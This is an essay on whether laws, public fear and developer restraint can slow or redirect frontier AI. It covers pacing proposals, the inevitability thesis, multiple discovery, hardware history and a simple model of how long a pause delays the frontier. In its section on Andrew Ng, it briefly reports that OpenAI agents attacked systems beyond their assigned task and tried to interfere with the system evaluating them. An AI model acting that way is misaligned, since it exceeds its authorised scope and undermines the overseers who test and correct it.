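# Can Regulation, Fear and Caution Shape Advanced AI Development, or Will Bold Developers Set Its Course?

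## What it means to shape the course of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data to do things such as write text, program computers and answer questions. Companies have improved it quickly since OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, and governments, voters and some of the companies themselves have tried to influence how it develops. People disagree about whether these efforts can succeed. Some think that whoever moves fastest will build advanced AI, and that rules and caution can only delay the work, distort it or hand it to someone else. Others think that laws, public fear and developers' own restraint have often changed when a technology arrived and what form it took, and can do the same with AI.

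The dispute became practical in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, but President Donald Trump did not. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (The Straits Times, 2026), he called the companies' fears "a hoax" and framed the matter as a contest with China.

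### How companies make frontier AI

"Frontier" AI means the most capable systems at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that build them. They use deep learning, which means training a neural network, a web of simple calculating units, on very large amounts of text, images and other data. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units (the "weights") whenever the output is wrong, so nobody writes the resulting abilities by hand. The model learns general patterns in a first round of training, and later rounds, called post-training, refine it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model is run. Earlier gains came mostly from making models bigger.

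All this takes specialised chips (whose capacity is called "compute"), data, skilled researchers and money. The same report put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of frontier developers small. In December 2026 the strongest models on sale come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers are some months behind. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), would limit the list to Anthropic and OpenAI, and doubts that anyone else will catch up.

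Development means training and improving a model, and deployment means putting it to use or on sale. A company can do a great deal of one without the other. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds large models, drew on this distinction in September. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026) reports his view that research is unlikely to slow, but that companies can withhold new capabilities from the public. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and this kind of deployment is irreversible because nobody can recall the model afterward. The distinction between development and deployment blurs when companies use unreleased models in-house to help build the next ones, as they now do. These models are already in use, though no customer has seen them, and their work is development.

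### Timing, direction and delay

Timing is the date at which a given AI capability first exists or comes into wide use. Musk's suggestion would change the date of wide use but not the date of first existence. Direction is the kinds of AI that companies build, with which safeguards and for which uses, at a given level of capability. The definition holds capability fixed because a company that releases a weaker model may have made it safer only by making it weaker, which is a change of timing.

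Delay is a difference between two dates. For a capability *c*,

$$D(c) = t_{\text{with restraint}}(c) - t_{\text{without restraint}}(c)$$

The second date is counterfactual, so every figure for a delay rests on an estimate. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. That extra time is a hoped-for value of *D* at one high level of *c*.

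How much a rule would slow AI progress depends on how capable AI already is. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, models two possible rules for American companies. One would make each company spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The other would bar companies from using any AI trained in the past nine months to do AI research. In the model, progress under the nine-month rule is faster than under the compute rule at low levels of capability and slower at high ones.

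The question also can't be answered without specifying a place. The same group defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a set capability appear within a given jurisdiction, and a delay in the United States can be longer than the delay worldwide.

### Four effects of one invented rule

A restraint such as a licensing rule can stop a technology, delay it, redirect it, or move it to another place or developer. For example, a country might require a licence for every training run that uses more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. *Innovation Can’t Win* (2024), an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes a California bill, SB 1047, that used the same threshold to identify the largest models. The bill, which the governor vetoed, would have made their developers liable for harms but would not have required a licence.

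A stop requires the regulator, and every other country with enough chips, to refuse every application. It also requires that developers not find a way to reach the same capability with smaller training runs. These conditions have to hold year after year, because if any of them fails, development can resume and the stop becomes a delay.

A simple delay requires much less. If the regulator approves most applications but takes ten months over each, the company trains the model it would have trained anyway, up to ten months late. The actual delay is probably shorter, since engineers keep working in the meantime. The AI Futures Project points out that during a pause companies could stockpile training data and keep making their models cheaper to run.

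Regulation can redirect AI development in ways legislators did or did not intend. If a regulator licenses only companies that can show certain safeguards, large models will have those safeguards. But a company may also keep its training runs just below the licensing threshold and put its effort into post-training and inference compute. Much of the recent progress has come from these two sources, so a limit on the size of training runs would not affect a good deal of it.

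Another possible effect is movement, where the company rents a data centre abroad or a foreign rival does the work instead, which is called replacement. Movement has to be kept separate from delay. Suppose the company would reach some capability in January 2028 without the licence, but in November with it. A foreign rival that was six months behind, and needs no licence, gets there in July. The company is delayed by ten months and the world by six, and a developer under different laws is now first.

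A real rule would have several of these effects at once. One applicant might give up, another might wait, a third might train a smaller model and a fourth might leave the country. Saying only that the rule "worked" or "failed" would leave out most of what happened.

### Where restraint comes from

Law, which includes statutes, executive orders and regulators' decisions, is the most visible source of restraint on AI development. Public fear can affect development without any new statute, through votes, stigma, lawsuits and lost customers. Voluntary restraint is a developer's or research community's choice to hold back when no law requires it.

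Anthropic offers current examples of voluntary restraint. It has committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI has said that it will follow. Amodei has also proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI, and Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026) notes that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until the industry has shared safety standards. The obvious obstacle is competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among developers that a slowdown may be necessary and that none of them can risk slowing down alone. The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, replied bluntly that a company frightened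 by its own unreleased models does not need anyone's permission to slow down.

Sacks added that the companies' motives were not purely altruistic, because a damaging cyberattack by their products would expose them to huge liability claims. If he is right, fear of lawsuits explains some of what looks like voluntary restraint. Amodei wants companies to agree on standards now because laws take time, but he also says that some agreements between competitors are legally difficult and need government support. Because these influences overlap, anyone crediting a change to regulation or to caution first has to separate them.

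### Two positions

Andrew Ng, who helped launch the research group Google Brain and co-founded the education company Coursera, thinks governments should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. His *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* to a US Senate forum compares AI to electric motors. A motor is a technology, and blenders and electric cars are applications of it. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can go into a dangerous medical device or power a laboratory that makes a bioweapon. Sensible governments therefore regulate medical devices and weapons instead of licensing motors by horsepower. Ng thinks size is a poor measure of an AI model's risk too, because a small model can give bad medical advice just as a large one can. He regards a model that is still being tested in a data centre as essentially a piece of mathematics.

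He does want rules that grow stricter with an application's danger and reach. A service with 100 million users would face stricter rules than a research project with 100, and large platforms would have to open themselves to scrutiny. But he opposes burdening development itself, because he expects that to hamper open-source software, entrench the biggest companies and delay the benefits for everyone.

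The invented licence illustrates his point about size quite well, since a company can train below the threshold and make up much of the difference later. His claim about models under test holds up less well. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act with little supervision) carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. Outlook India reports that they attacked systems they had not been told to target and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Nobody had sold those agents to a customer for that purpose. A scheme that scales its rules to the number of users would also do little to regulate a company that uses an unreleased model to build a stronger one. Ng has changed his view of the risks a little. *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (Ng, 2026) accepts that AI's skill at finding software flaws poses a legitimate risk, and calls a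 White House order on frontier models a reasonable compromise. He has not changed his view on human extinction. In September he said that warnings about it distract from practical safety work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* (2026).

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces they face are weaker than most observers think. She lists valuable technologies that worries about safety or ethics appear to have slowed drastically, including nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. Minor obstacles can also have large effects. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but by her account nobody made a serious effort to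 turn it into a drug until 1939.

Grace also suspects that people who think about AI treat any force above zero as if it were unlimited, and she objects to this. On this reasoning, a delay that must end some day counts as no delay, and a rule that misses one project counts as useless. She uses "slowing down" broadly, to cover a general loss of speed, a shift of effort towards less dangerous work, and a halt to some kinds of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. In the terms used above, these are delay, redirection and a stop (possibly a temporary one). She discusses movement to another developer as an objection and answers it at length.

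Her list shows that restraint happens, but it is weaker evidence than it may look. She chose the cases because something had slowed them, and their economic value is her guess. Readers can't use the list to estimate how often restraint fails or how long it might delay AI.

### Where the positions conflict

Much of what Ng and Grace argue is compatible. Ng believes that restraint can have an effect. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026) argues that exaggerated fears stifled nuclear power, and warns that a bad law in a single American state could stifle AI development across the country and potentially the world. Grace could accept nearly all of that as a claim about what fear and law can do.

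*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) defends the inevitability thesis, which holds that roughly the same technologies arrive in roughly the same order whatever people choose. Yet it allows that delaying a technology or regulating its use may be possible. Grace, meanwhile, does not expect anyone to avoid human-level AI forever. Both camps can therefore agree that AI will arrive eventually and that people can change when it does.

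They disagree about the direction AI will take. Barnett and colleagues say that technologies also arrive in roughly the same *way*, and they think companies will end up building AI that replaces workers entirely, even if many people would prefer tools that assist them. If that is correct, nobody can choose the form of AI for long. They also disagree about how long restraint can delay AI. The inevitability thesis is true for most practical purposes if the delay is three months, but saying that AI will arrive "eventually" means much less if the delay can be thirty years. Grace suspects that regulation and public distaste often delay technologies by much more than a year or two.

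Ng and Grace disagree mainly about what people ought to do. Whether AI *can* be slowed is a different question from whether it *should* be. Amodei thinks that companies and governments can slow AI and should. Ng thinks that they could, and fears it. Barnett and colleagues argue separately that full automation is inevitable and that it is desirable, and a reader could accept either claim and reject the other. In 2022 Grace was unsure whether slowing AI in the near term was a good idea, though she tentatively guessed that it was. She has since taken a side, and Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, credits her with a case for pausing as soon as possible. Her claim that people make real choices about technology did not depend on that change of mind. Grace uses nuclear power as evidence that restraint works, while Ng uses it to warn of the harm restraint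 can do, and both can be right.

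## Is the course of technology fixed in advance?

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil run Mechanize, a company that works towards automating the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in the way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. Their case rests on five premises:

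1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions, so they come in roughly a fixed order. Nobody could build a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses.
2. Once the earlier inventions exist, the next one follows soon, and several people often find it independently.
3. Societies with no contact end up with the same basic technologies.
4. Restraint works only when a technology has a good substitute or pays off slowly.
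5. AI has no substitute, and it pays off quickly.

If all five hold, advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone decides. The essay's claim that AI will fully replace workers rests on a separate argument. It ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize, so its writers gain if readers believe the essay. Luke Drago, one of its most thorough critics, also has a stake. In *Technocalvinism*, he argues that people can steer AI towards helping workers, and his company, Workshop Labs, is trying to build such AI.

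### How much order dependence imposes

Inventions depend on earlier ones, as Drago accepts, but this rules out only some of the orders in which they could arrive. Suppose five inventions all need electricity but not each other. Electricity has to come first, and the five can then arrive in any of 120 orders. Drago gives the example of computer security, which nobody could develop before there were networks to defend. But he sees no reason in principle why tools for attack must come before tools for defence.

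Barnett and colleagues can answer that economic incentives determine which of the remaining orders inventions follow, because people build the most profitable thing first. That may often be right, but profits depend partly on taxes, subsidies and patents, which people set. To show that the order is fixed despite this, Barnett and colleagues need evidence that inventions appear on schedule, and multiple discovery may provide it.

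### What multiple discovery shows

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of making aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray took nearly identical telephone designs to the patent office. Barnett and colleagues also quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that such "multiples" were the normal pattern in science and that it was discoveries made only once that needed explaining.

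Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called discoveries "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a good number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Barnett and colleagues' essay leaves out the condition about attention. Social needs and developments inside a science can both direct that attention, and it is the condition that funding, fear and law can most easily change. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton also believed that one scientific genius does the work of many lesser scientists. If he was right, a single scientist's career can change the date of a discovery.

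In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia list and looked for other people who had plausibly been working on each. For 105, he found someone else who had at least described a mechanism that could have worked or seriously tried to build one. For 72, or 38%, more than one inventor succeeded or came close. The rate varied little between decades or fields. Potter had to make many judgement calls, especially about whether a second inventor had really worked alone. Thomas Hancock, for example, seems to have developed his vulcanisation process only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

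Ordinary discoveries have far fewer duplicates. Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, gathers estimates of how often two scientists independently produce the same result, and most of the usable ones fall around 2–3% of papers. For American patents the figure is about 0.02%. He then asks how long the world would have waited if the discoverer had given up. If the chance that somebody else makes the discovery in any one year is *p*, the chance that nobody has made it after *n* years is

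$$(1-p)^n$$

If *p*, the chance each year that someone makes a missing discovery, is 2–3%, the chance that it is still missing after twenty years is between 54% and 67%. Clancy thinks important ideas attract many more people, which would raise *p*. At 10% a year, the chance that the discovery is still missing after twenty years falls to 12%. He concludes that the main trunk of science and technology is robust, but that the positions of the branches and twigs are not. The ideas most at risk of staying undiscovered are those whose importance nobody sees in advance.

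That is good evidence for the inevitability thesis when the prize is large and obvious, as it is for more capable AI. But even at 10% a year, the median wait for a second discoverer is between six and seven years, which is a long time in AI. The wait for the next frontier model must be much shorter, because several companies are racing to build it. A safety method that only a handful of researchers care about may have a rate closer to 2% a year, at which the median wait is over thirty years. If so, AI capabilities could be nearly inevitable even though the safeguards for them are not.

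Multiples also provide little evidence of when an invention first became possible. When two people reach the same invention in the same year, it was possible by then, but it may have been possible for decades. Potter notes more than thirty attempts to build a mechanical reaper in England and Scotland between 1786 and 1831. The inventions in a multiple can also differ in form. Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons built different types of steam turbine two years apart.

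With help from Anthropic's model Claude, Potter has since examined how much earlier a wide range of inventions could have appeared. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) summarises Potter's finding that most useful technologies came fairly soon after they became possible, though a few, such as the stethoscope and general anaesthesia, came very late. This supports Barnett and colleagues. However, "fairly soon" can mean more than a decade. Powered flight counts as only just behind its time, although it became feasible in the late 1880s and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. A similar delay for AI would last from 2026 into the 2040s.

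The delay in developing penicillin was shorter but much stranger. Grace points out that bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930, so demand was enormous. People had also noticed for thousands of years that moulds and some plants held back infections. Yet nobody seriously developed Fleming's discovery for eleven years. A determinist can fairly reply that the drug did arrive, and that nobody was holding it back on purpose. The case is evidence about the strength of economic forces, not direct evidence about whether restraint works. Still, such a long delay makes it hard to believe that incentives lead people to develop every idea as soon as it is ready.

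Potter's list is also a skewed sample, since it includes only inventions that somebody made and that later mattered. It can show that successful inventions often had several inventors, but not that everything feasible and valuable gets built, because it leaves out whatever nobody built. Past predictions of inevitability would be a fairer sample, and they have a mixed record. The Convivial Society's *Resistance Is Futile* recalls the excitement over Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, which the public turned out not to want. Other companies have since sold camera glasses with more success, so a determinist could count Glass's failure as a delay, but it is hard to think of a failed product that couldn't be excused in the same way.

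### Did isolated societies converge?

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues note that both societies nevertheless had irrigated farming, street grids, currency, the number zero, nobles, tax officials and standing armies. They argue that this happened because most problems have only one efficient solution. They compare this to biology, where vertebrates and cephalopods such as the octopus separately evolved camera-like eyes.

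The wheel doesn't fit well on their list of things that distant civilisations all developed. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys, but they had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. The Maya built raised stone roads, one of them over sixty miles long, and travelled them on foot. Drago doesn't accept the usual explanation, that Mesoamericans had no animals to pull a cart, because people can push wheelbarrows and because the Incas had llamas but used them to carry packs.

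The best determinist reply draws on a distinction in Jason Crawford's *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* (Roots of Progress). An invention needs to be technically possible, and it also needs a market. Perhaps carts weren't worth making in mountains and forests without oxen or horses. This is plausible, and it supports the idea that incentives determine the outcome, but it also makes the outcome depend on local conditions, which people sometimes change.

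The similarities are real but very broad. Barnett and colleagues mention that writing appeared on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt, bamboo in China and bark paper in Mesoamerica, and they treat such differences as details. Writing also appeared in Mesopotamia more than two thousand years before it did in Mesoamerica. At this level of generality, it is safe to predict that humanity will build advanced AI. Whether developers test their models properly or publish the weights is about as fine a detail as the choice between clay and papyrus, but the direction of AI development consists of such details.

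Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when German and Allied scientists could no longer easily read each other's journals. Citations to papers from the other side fell by 85% relative to citations from before the war, and the subjects that the two groups worked on drifted further apart each year until the war ended. Mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis spent twenty years asking everyone he could think of in America about one problem, then found that Soviet colleagues had done a great deal of work on such questions. But Clancy adds that American mathematics doesn't seem to have improved dramatically when the Soviet results arrived. Both blocs still built jet aircraft, computers and hydrogen bombs, so their main technologies were much the same.

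### The hardware lottery

The history of AI doesn't fit well with the idea that its timing was inevitable. Backpropagation, the method by which a neural network learns from its errors, dates from 1963, and other researchers reinvented it in 1976 and again in 1988. Although this is a very clear case of multiple discovery, it took roughly three decades for most researchers to accept deep neural networks as a promising approach.

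Sara Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that unsuitable computers held back neural networks. A research idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available machines and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Ordinary processors carry out instructions largely one at a time, while neural networks need many simple multiplications done at once. Researchers had pointed out this mismatch by the early 1980s, but specialised machines were too expensive without a mass market. Meanwhile the popular programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited a rival approach in which programmers wrote out rules of logic by hand.

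The deadlock ended when graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers had developed to draw images for video games, turned out to be very good at the multiplications that neural networks need. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

This complicates the essay's one piece of evidence from AI. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chipmaker NVIDIA that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 only two years later, in 2022. But the chips were available because people had spent decades buying video games and AI companies had then bought chips in bulk, so part of what the essay treats as a prerequisite was the result of earlier choices. Drago thinks other choices also brought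 AI forward. Google published its design for the Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donations.

A determinist can say that chips were always going to become faster and more parallel, and that once they did, neural networks won. The rival approach had better machines for years and still lost, so this argument seems right to me, though incomplete.

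 The date is another matter, because Hooker's history includes a wait of decades.

Hardware also affects which AI designs researchers try today. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design meant to handle rotated images better. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips that companies now build for mainstream networks. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly argues that the Transformer attracted more money and better software because its calculations fit GPUs unusually well, and that its dominance then came to look inevitable. This doesn't prove that the neglected designs were better, and Hooker admits that it is hard to tell how an idea would have fared on different hardware. Algorithms can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for chips that don't yet exist, which would give manufacturers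 a reason to make them.

### Small causes with large effects

Other critics reject the picture of a stream altogether. They argue that a few people at a few moments have enormous influence, so history is too sensitive to small disturbances for its course to be fixed. For example, on 26 September 1983, Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had reported it as a real attack, a nuclear war might have followed.

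Determinists can reasonably answer that most disturbances don't change where technology ends up. Printers in China used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it was poorly suited to a script with thousands of characters, and printing changed Europe first. Today people everywhere read type on screens, including in Chinese. On this view, accidents determine who reaches a technology first and how long others take to reach it. Petrov's case shows the limit of that answer, since a large enough war could have set technology back by generations, but it doesn't show that different inventions would have followed. People who want to shape AI can take some encouragement from his case, but an argument from rare accidents gives them no method for doing so.

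### When restraint fails

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have held some technologies back. They say this was possible with nuclear power because it had substitutes such as coal and gas, and with human cloning because its payoff would take decades or longer. But they argue that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Their main example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop their spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, but gave up within five years.

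These cases support different conclusions. In another of the essay's examples, Catholic monarchs licensed and censored the printing press but failed to hold back Protestantism, a consequence of printing. The essay doesn't say how long the British ban delayed industry elsewhere. Encryption is the weakest guide to AI development, because it is mathematics that anyone can copy for free, whereas training a frontier model takes a building full of scarce chips. Encryption is a better guide to models whose weights are already public. Nine countries have nuclear weapons more than eighty years after the first ones were built, and many others have the means to build them but haven't.

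Drago's strongest objection is that the claim can't be proved wrong, because a determinist can decide whether a technology's advantage was decisive by looking at whether people developed it. The essay is open to this objection because it starts with inventions in general and later narrows to those with overwhelming advantages. A determinist could fix this by estimating beforehand how large a technology's advantage would be and how soon it would arrive, then checking whether restraint held. This seems fair for cloning, where the slow benefit was predictable because a cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other.

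He is more persuasive about substitutes, which the essay treats as things a society either has or lacks. For a long time fossil fuels had no good rival. Governments then subsidised renewable energy while it was still too expensive to compete, and the unit cost of solar power fell with each doubling of total production, a pattern called a learning curve. Solar power now competes with fossil fuels on price. So people can sometimes create the conditions that make restraint easy. A determinist would reply that solar power won because it became cheap, and that this took decades. There may not be that much time to develop substitutes for advanced AI.

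The remaining premise is that AI has no substitute. This is probably true of AI as a whole, because no other technology seems likely to do almost any task. But a society choosing between two kinds of AI can substitute one for the other. The premise therefore supports the claim that advanced AI will arrive in some form much better than the claim that one particular form will. The essay's warning that a country that holds back will fall far behind depends on what its rivals do, and so on how developers replace one another.

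### What the essay concedes about delay

Barnett and colleagues accept that barriers can delay a technology, but they give no upper limit for the delay, and in discussing cloning they allow for at least a generation. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who also defends inevitability, suggests that if history ran again from the start, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order (Kelly, 2010). Yet in The Technium's *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, he recalls seeing a working picture phone at the 1964 World's Fair and expecting to own one any day. It took about 45 years before he was using one in ordinary life.

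Mechanize's own recruiting also suggests that people can change when a technology arrives. Drago asks why anyone would need to hire people to bring about the inevitable. The founders can reply without contradiction that they want to hasten it, as their essay says. But they must then think that a small company can change the date. If it can, a law or a shortage of willing engineers can presumably delay the technology.

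Some determinists find the essay too fatalistic. One of them, Keller, argues in *Water Above the Ocean* that the way a society produces its goods largely predicts what the society is like. For example, rice needs shared irrigation and so favours larger groups, while wheat suits family farms. This claim is about how technology affects people, and it doesn't imply that people have no say in which technologies they get. Keller responds to the image of the stream by pointing out that much of the world's water is not at the bottom of the sea. Some of it sits in lakes and glaciers miles up, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The Amish still live without much of modern technology. Keller concedes that in feudal times a stronger neighbour would have conquered a less efficient society, which is roughly what Barnett and colleagues expect to happen to a country without AI.

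Keller's better argument is that people can still affect how an inevitable outcome comes about. Britain was going to lose its empire eventually, but Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, while in India independence came with hundreds of thousands of deaths. Barnett has himself given a reason to care about how automation comes about. Drago quotes Barnett's guess, from earlier in 2025, that there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. It matters a good deal to anyone who lives on a wage whether that happens in 20 years or closer to 100.

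In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy expects major technologies to appear eventually in some form, but thinks policy can still have a big effect on their timing, sequence and details. This middle position fits this evidence better than the essay's position does.

### Does AI have to replace workers?

Barnett and colleagues give a separate argument for their claim about full automation, using the example of cleaning rooms. A company could give a cleaner better tools, or it could build a robot that cleans without help. However good the tools are, someone has to be in the room to use them, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Barnett and colleagues extend this reasoning to virtually every job and conclude that AI that replaces people will be more competitive in the long run than AI that assists them.

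A little algebra shows how strong the argument is. Suppose a worker with an AI tool produces value $q_w$ per hour, at a cost of the wage $w$ plus the cost $c$ of running the AI. The AI alone produces $q_a$ at cost $c$. A company that can run as many copies as it likes gets more for its money from the AI alone when

$$\frac{q_a}{c} > \frac{q_w}{w + c}$$

If a worker earns $50 an hour, an AI costs $5 an hour, and together they produce $100 of value an hour, the team returns about $1.80 for each dollar spent. The AI alone returns $2 per dollar even if it produces only $10 an hour, so it is more cost-effective even though adding the worker would produce $90 more an hour. The gap widens as AI gets cheaper.

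But the inequality holds only where output can be added together. Ten slow robots can still get the rooms clean, but ten mediocre bridge designs don't make one safe bridge. In work like bridge design, people keep their jobs as long as they improve the result, and the essay doesn't say when they will stop improving it. Governments can also change the costs. If the AI alone produces $60 an hour, a tax or insurance bill of $28 for each hour it works unsupervised would bring it level with the team. A law that requires a doctor's signature on a prescription removes the AI-only option entirely. Such rules may be foolish, and they may not survive competition from places without them, but they change which kind of AI is profitable.

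Drago argues that the market will help makers of assistive AI, because far more individuals want tools that keep them employable than there are companies looking to automate. He expects these makers to get faster feedback and move down their learning curve sooner. He wrote when AI agents were still clumsy, and that part of his case is now out of date. By December 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He also doesn't really address the fact that the same model can power an assistant and a replacement. Solar panels did not become more like coal plants as they improved, but each improvement to an AI assistant brings it closer to doing the job alone.

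Drago's argument about the order of events is stronger. People need an income to buy tools that help them work, so if automation comes first, the market for those tools may shrink before they become cheap. He therefore wants investors and engineers to back assistive AI now, though he admits he can't guarantee this will work.

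## If one developer slows down, does another take its place?

Even if investors follow Drago's advice and back AI that assists workers, other companies may build the AI that replaces them. People raise the same objection to almost every kind of restraint. The blogger Scott Alexander's version, as Grace summarises it, is that efforts to slow AI would mostly slow the United States, and criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so "the reckless ones will get there first".

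### The replacement argument

The argument about companies is that if a careful developer leading the field slowed down to work on safety, its rivals would keep going and catch up. One of them would then reach the capability the careful company was holding back from, at about the date that company would have reached it if it hadn't slowed down. Because this rival takes less care, the world would get the same AI with worse safeguards and no extra time to prepare.

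The conclusion holds only if all of these steps are true. If the nearest rival is a year behind, it can't get there by the leader's original date. If it depends on the leader's work, it will slow down too. And if it is at least as careful as the company it overtakes, the slowdown gains no time, but it doesn't make the world less safe.

The same argument applies between countries, usually with the United States as the careful leader and China as the follower. Congress could pass a law that binds both Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody can pass one that binds both the United States and China. The country that lost would also give up military security, not only sales. Amodei accepts much of this argument. He writes that not building AI may place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", which is one reason he wants to slow development rather than stop it. Trump draws a harsher conclusion. Kumari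 (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

### How many months a pause buys

Suppose the leader is *g* months ahead and pauses for *p* months, while the follower's pace does not change. The next capability arrives when the leader resumes or when the follower gets there, whichever happens first. The delay to the frontier is therefore

$$D = \min(p, g)$$

If a company with a four-month lead pauses for two months, it delays the frontier by two months. If it pauses for 12 months, it delays the frontier by only four, because a competitor has caught up by then. So the argument that another developer will take its place is wrong about pauses shorter than the lead, which delay the frontier by their full length and leave the careful company still ahead. The argument is right about the last eight months of the 12-month pause, which delay only the company that pauses.

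A pause also uses up the lead. After the two-month pause, the leader is only two months ahead, so another pause of three months would delay the frontier by only two months. Unless the company rebuilds its lead, its pauses can't delay the frontier by more than four months in total. A company in second place can't delay the frontier at all by pausing, unless it was about to overtake the leader. Kumari reports that Amodei acknowledges the same limit for countries, because the lead over China constrains how far democracies can slow down by themselves.

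The follower's pace probably would change, however. Let *v* be its speed during the pause, where 1 is its usual speed. It then needs *g*/*v* months to close the gap, and

$$D = \min(p, g/v)$$

With a lead of four months, the frontier is delayed by this many months:

| Follower's speed during the pause | 2-month pause | 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Half its usual speed | 2 | 8 |
| Unchanged | 2 | 4 |
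| A third faster | 2 | 3 |

When the leading developer slows down, a follower that has been copying it slows down too. One way to copy is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the term "drafting" instead, from cycling, where a rider who stays close behind another meets less wind. Followers also learn which efficiency tricks have worked, read blog posts about promising methods, buy the same training material more cheaply and sometimes steal secrets. Grace suggests that a company could slow its rivals by publishing less of its helpful research. But a pause doesn't remove what the leader has already released, so a follower may keep its usual speed until it has nearly caught up and has little left to copy.

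A follower speeds up if it hires the paused company's engineers, or wins its customers and spends the money on chips. But while a pause may drive away engineers who find the company too slow, it may also keep some who would have left because the company frightened them. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had *not* paused.

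### When several companies pause together

Suppose three companies trail the leader by four, five and ten months. If the leader alone pauses for a year, the frontier is delayed by four months. If the second company also pauses, the delay grows only to five months, because the third is close behind. If the third pauses too, the delay grows to ten months. The delay depends on how far the best developer outside the agreement is behind the leader, so adding companies to the agreement helps only if it widens that gap.

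Each of the three companies also loses less in a joint pause than it would by pausing alone, since they keep their places relative to one another. The fourth company has the most to gain by staying out. A law that covered every American developer would remove that incentive within the United States, but the strongest developer not covered would then be Chinese.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. If the Americans paused, Chinese developers could catch up by copying them, but would have to make further advances on their own. If the estimates are right, an American pause of more than a year would probably delay the world's frontier by between six and fourteen months.

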